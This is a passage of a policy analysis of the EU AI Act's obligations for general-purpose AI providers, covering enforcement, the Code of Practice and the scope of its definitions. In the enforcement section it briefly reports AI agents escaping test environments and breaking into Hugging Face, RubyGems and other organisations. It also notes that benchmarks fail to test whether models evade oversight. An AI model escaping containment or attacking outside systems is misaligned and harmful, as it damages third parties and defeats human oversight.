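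Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. But compute is an imperfect measure of capability, since a smaller model with better training data can outperform a larger, older one. The Act therefore allows a provider to argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also put a model in the systemic-risk class despite low compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, and it must adjust the threshold when technology makes it out of date.

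Under Article 55, a provider in this class must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

Releasing the model openly doesn't help here. An open-source model with systemic risk carries every duty, including the two kinds of documentation.

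### What signing the Code of Practice does

The Act doesn't specify what counts as a good evaluation or an adequate copyright policy. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides much of this detail. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models, and a much longer one on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk.

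Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The AI Office also promised to treat signatories' incomplete compliance as good faith for the first year, until August 2026.

Even if a company signs the Code and the AI Office accepts that it follows it, the Office could still find that the company has broken the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that a provider is presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard the EU has officially recognised. No such standard exists for GPAI models, and by October the Commission hadn't asked anyone to write one.

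OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025.

### Enforcement so far

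The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes, and restrict a model or pull it from the EU market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is half the maximum in the 2021 draft for breaches of its data requirements. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation on how the Commission runs evaluations and fining cases followed on 10 August.

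Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include every model that existed when the brief came out, and few people will still be using those models by the deadline.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how the leading developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies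 about copyright. A year after developers became obliged to publish a summary of their training data, many had published only a sketchy one or none.

The Commission's first enforcement step is a request. If a company ignores it, the Commission can issue a second one and fine the company for not answering. It can then conduct evaluations, order the company to take specific measures, and fine it for breaking the underlying rules.

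By then the Commission had a more urgent problem, because in July an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies.

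It isn't clear that the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption applies here. The Commission disagrees, and told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which may help the Commission's case, though a lab can reply that it never planned to test anything on Hugging Face. The Commission's reading fits better with the duty to reduce risks that arise in development, which would mean little if it began only at release. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

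Critics mostly complain about how slowly the Commission is moving and how few people it has. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates models. Earlier in 2026, Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Either figure is small for a body that has to question more than 30 companies and test the best models in the world. Benifei told Soares that the powers were sufficient but that the Office needed political backing, resources and technical expertise. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software-sharing service.

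In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict enforcement. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the Commission to use its full range of enforcement measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. This second request seems more important, because a provider can't be fined for a false declaration unless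 someone can tell that it's false.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new timetable

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and expanded the AI Office's role. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying GPAI model. The typical case is a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, certain high-risk systems, and AI for police and border control. The Office can now inspect premises, accept binding commitments from companies, and impose penalties that grow until a company complies.

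The Omnibus also postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. National regulators were also late. Only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

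| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for GPAI models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

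This reverses the 2021 design, which focused almost entirely on high-risk uses and barely addressed the underlying models. The Act as adopted in 2024 already scheduled the obligations for model developers a year before those for the listed high-risk uses. The Omnibus extended that gap to 28 months.

The large company already has to give the small firm the information it needs to meet its duties as the provider of a high-risk résumé-screening tool, but those duties don't apply until December 2027. Until then, the small firm can sell the tool to employers without the risk management, data checks or conformity assessment the Act will require, and a rejected applicant has to rely on data-protection and non-discrimination law.

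## Which of the brief's five demands does the law meet?

The Act comes closest to meeting the brief's demand on disclaimers and falls furthest short on bias and privacy, the harms that the brief described in most detail. It partly meets the other three demands, and much depends on guidance that the Commission can rewrite without asking Parliament.

### Breadth

The Act defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. This definition is not limited to chatbots, but a company cannot easily use it to check whether its own model is general enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore provide a test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as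 text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

The Commission's compute figure is a hundredth of the amount that triggers the systemic-risk duties, and roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data. The Commission chose language as a criterion because models that generate language can communicate, store knowledge and reason. It raised the compute figure after a public consultation, on the grounds that the smaller models among its examples came from academics and non-profits.

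Some models pass the test but still aren't GPAI models. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech. It generates text and is well over the threshold, but if transcription is all it does well, it isn't a GPAI model. The same goes for models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or compose songs.

This excludes much of the brief's list. Large text-to-image generators are covered, and so are translation and summarising when a large language model does them. The Commission gives speech recognition as an example of what is excluded. Face recognition, locating objects in pictures and reverse image search are excluded because they produce neither language nor pictures from text. The statistical models for hospital and welfare data are excluded for the same reason, and almost certainly also because they use too little compute.

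Leaving out the welfare formula does little harm, since the high-risk rules will cover it. Leaving out a face-recognition model that a cloud company sells to hundreds of customers does more. Once the high-risk rules apply, the supplier of such a model will have to agree in writing with the maker of a high-risk system on what information and technical access to provide, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026. That should help the customer, but the agreement is a contract between two businesses, and the supplier doesn't have to test the model for errors on different ethnic groups under this rule.

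The test also leaves out models that are powerful within a single science. For example, EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 takes part of a protein's sequence, structure or function and predicts the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3's provider should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, and concludes that the Act doesn't currently require this.

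The guidelines more or less rule out ESM3 as a general-purpose model, because it doesn't generate human language and their out-of-scope examples include models of physical systems. Under the Act itself, ESM3 arguably qualifies. Its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and a recital treats models with at least a billion as general if they were trained on large amounts of data without human labels. ESM3 also performs several tasks, but they all concern proteins, and the Act doesn't specify whether generality within one field is enough.

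A model that isn't general-purpose can't be a GPAI model with systemic risk, however dangerous it is. Yet the Act's criteria for designating systemic-risk models list biological sequences as a type of input and output to consider. Lawmakers apparently had models that handle such sequences in mind, but the Commission's test for whether a model is general-purpose excludes them.

The smallest version is probably even further from qualifying than Qureshi and colleagues think. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, on 771 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the figure should be about

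6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21,

which is below the 10^23 line. The model would have had to go through its data about 15 times to reach it. The published figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, dropping the language requirement, one of the remedies they suggest, would bring in the largest version but not the small one that anybody can download. Their proposal to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose would take longer, because it means amending the Act, but it fits the problem better.

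The guidelines aren't binding, and they allow exceptions that either include or exclude models. For now, the law only partly meets the first demand. Its definition is broad, but the test narrows it mostly to language models and image generators, which is what the brief warned against.

### Bias and privacy

The Act accepts the brief's premise that a model can carry risks of its own, regardless of the product it is used in. Its definition of systemic risk, reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers harm to fundamental rights and requires that the harm can spread "at scale across the value chain". That last condition is close to the brief's own position.

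The Code of Practice names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Biased decisions and leaks of personal data aren't on the list, and the brief never mentioned loss of control.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Code includes discriminatory bias among a model's "propensities", the behavioural tendencies that a provider should examine as possible sources of systemic risk. Annex XI of the Act (reprinted at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires GPAI providers to document their "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable". The AI Office can therefore find out how a company looked for bias, but the company doesn't have to reduce the bias it found unless it amounts to a systemic risk.

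There is a decent legal argument for keeping bias off the list. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and bias is not limited to those models, since GPT-3 was already linking Muslims with violence in 2021. The EU also had laws on discrimination and personal data before the AI Act, but little on models that escape their developers' control.

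But the definition also includes a model's reach, and the most capable models are the ones companies trust to run hiring and lending agents. Mohammad and Sheikh found that frontier models still treat Muslims differently in those tasks. If thousands of employers use the same model, a single prejudice could affect applicants wherever they apply. The Commission could treat that as a systemic risk without amending the Act.

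Privacy gets even less attention, because the duties on training content mainly concern copyright. The second demand is mostly unmet. Lawmakers agreed that models can be dangerous in themselves, but the Code concentrated on different dangers from those in the brief.

### Records and standards

Gebru and colleagues wanted developers to be "accountable for the data they use and design choices they make". The Act does cover development, because the documentation has to explain where the data came from, how the developer selected and cleaned it, and what the developer did to spot unsuitable sources. In the Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories commit to keeping this documentation up to date.

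Apart from the duties on copyright and systemic risk, the third demand has led only to a duty to keep records. Having to describe the data is much weaker than having to meet a standard for it. The maker of a high-risk résumé tool will have to show that its training data is good enough, while the developer of the underlying model only has to document what it used. A developer that honestly records that its data is badly skewed has met its documentation duty.

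This was a reasonable compromise given Hacker and colleagues' objection to open-ended risk plans, but lawmakers could have added a few minimum tests for bias or memorised personal data.

A firm that fine-tunes another company's model normally takes over as provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the original training compute, a threshold that is very hard to reach. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so a firm would need roughly 5 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. A million job applications of 1,000 tokens each total 1 billion tokens, one five-thousandth of that amount.

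The Commission admits that few firms meet this threshold today and says the rule is mainly meant for future cases. If the original model has systemic risk, a firm that meets the threshold must also take on the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission.

A firm that can't find out or estimate the original compute instead uses a fixed figure of one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or one-third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. For a model the size of Llama 3, the fixed figure is about 60 times lower than one-third of the actual compute, so a developer that keeps its compute secret could cause its customers to become providers sooner.

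The rule mostly suits the brief, because a developer can't claim that a customer's small adjustment turned the model into somebody else's. Its weakness is that it relies on the amount of compute used, and a little training can do a lot of damage. With little compute, a firm could teach a model to ignore its safety training or make it memorise private records, without taking on a model provider's duties.

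### What a disclaimer still does

The AI Act closes a loophole in the Council's 2022 text, under which a developer could have escaped all its duties by prohibiting high-risk uses. Article 53 has an exemption for open-source models, but a developer that forbids high-risk uses must still document its model for downstream firms. Annex XII requires that documentation to include the acceptable use policy.

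A smaller loophole remains for AI systems. Suppose the résumé-screening firm starts from the large company's finished chatbot instead of the bare model. If it turns the chatbot into a hiring tool, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the large company no longer counts as that system's provider. The large company must still cooperate. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this includes, where relevant, handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But none of this applies if the company has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The amendment made the required help more valuable but kept this exemption, so companies have more reason to use it.

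The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for companies to use disclaimers to avoid the high-risk classification. A system would count as high-risk if the company presents it as useful for nearly everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's examples or marketing promote them. A system whose terms ban its use in hiring could therefore still count as high-risk if an advertisement shows a recruiter ranking candidates with it.

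A company that rules out use in hiring in all its materials seems safe, though, even if it knows that customers ignore the ban. Under the Council's tougher version, an exclusion failed if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. The draft is closer to the looser rule that Bitkom proposed in 2022.

The Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that adoption was due by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The draft covers only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission is writing separate guidelines on Article 25, and those may explain what "clearly specified" means.

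One kind of disclaimer can still move all of a model provider's duties to another firm. If a developer supplies its model to a firm outside the EU that builds it into a product sold in the EU, the developer normally counts as the model's provider. But according to the European Commission's guidelines, the firm that built the product becomes the model's provider if the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The law firm Paul Weiss described this as a possible safe harbour for developers outside the EU, and noted that the guidelines don't explain how to make the exclusion.

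So the résumé-screening firm's position depends on what it bought and where:

- If it licensed a model offered in the EU, it should get the documentation despite a ban on hiring, though the developer could refuse to sell to it or cut it off.
- If it adapted a chatbot whose maker had ruled out high-risk uses, it loses the right to the maker's help under Article 25.
- If it is an American firm that built its tool on a model whose developer excluded the EU, and it sells the tool to German employers anyway, it must document training data it has probably never seen.

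In the last case, all the responsibility falls on the party that knows least, which is almost exactly what the brief warned against. This case should be rare, because the leading developers want European customers. The law mostly meets the fourth demand.

### Tests, and who helped write the rules

The Act doesn't name any benchmark that a model must pass. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Standardised evaluation could eventually become the checkbox exercise that Gebru and colleagues worried about, but the "state of the art" requirement at least obliges companies to keep up with better methods.

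Prandi and colleagues tried to measure how badly a narrower rule would have worked. They chose five benchmarks that seemed relevant to the Code from those OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google used in their public reports. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, for a total of 194,955 questions. They had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question by which of the Code's 13 capabilities and nine propensities it tested. They checked the labels against human experts' annotations of a sample of 597 questions. After allowing for chance, agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect.

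In the average benchmark, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. (A question could count more than once.) Only 31 questions in the whole collection concerned cyberattacks, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research on its own. About 56,000 questions concerned bias, but 96% of them came from a single benchmark that covers nine characteristics from a mostly Western point of view.

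The headline figures need some care. In the study, the benchmarks cover 88.2% of harmful manipulation, mainly because questions about false statements and bias count towards that risk. Only 642 questions were about manipulating or deceiving people. The study also left out tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, although its own survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic used them, so its count of 17 is a poor measure of how much biological testing companies do. It excludes confidential evaluations by outside organisations such as METR and Apollo as well. Multiple-choice questions are also unlikely to reveal whether a model would evade oversight.

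The study does show that good scores on these six benchmarks wouldn't satisfy Article 55. This supports the brief's warning, and lawmakers were right not to put such tests into the Act.

The brief also wanted civil society and independent researchers to help shape the rules. On paper they did, since independent experts wrote the Code and nearly 1,000 participants, including civil society groups, could comment on the drafts. But the model makers also had separate workshops with the experts in charge. According to the European Commission, its consultation on the GPAI guidelines was also open to civil society and lasted one month.

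Civil society groups could comment on the Code, but that doesn't mean they had much influence. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, but the final version leaves it out of the four that signatories must always assess. Since discrimination was one of civil society's main concerns, the omission suggests that these groups didn't have a strong say. It doesn't prove that companies got their way, because the experts may simply have accepted the legal argument that bias isn't specific to the most capable models.

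| The brief's demand | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Define GPAI broadly | Partly met | The Commission's test leaves out face recognition, speech recognition and models like ESM3 |
| Address harms in the model itself | Mostly unmet | Providers must document how they look for bias, but the Code's four mandatory risks omit bias and privacy |
| Regulate development as well as use | Partly met | Most providers must keep records, and only those with systemic-risk models must reduce risks |
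| Don't let disclaimers end responsibility | Mostly met | Article 53 has no such exception, but Article 25 and the rule on excluding the EU leave gaps |
| Avoid narrow tests and consult widely | Met on tests, partly met on consultation | The Act fixes no benchmark; civil society could comment, but model makers had extra access |
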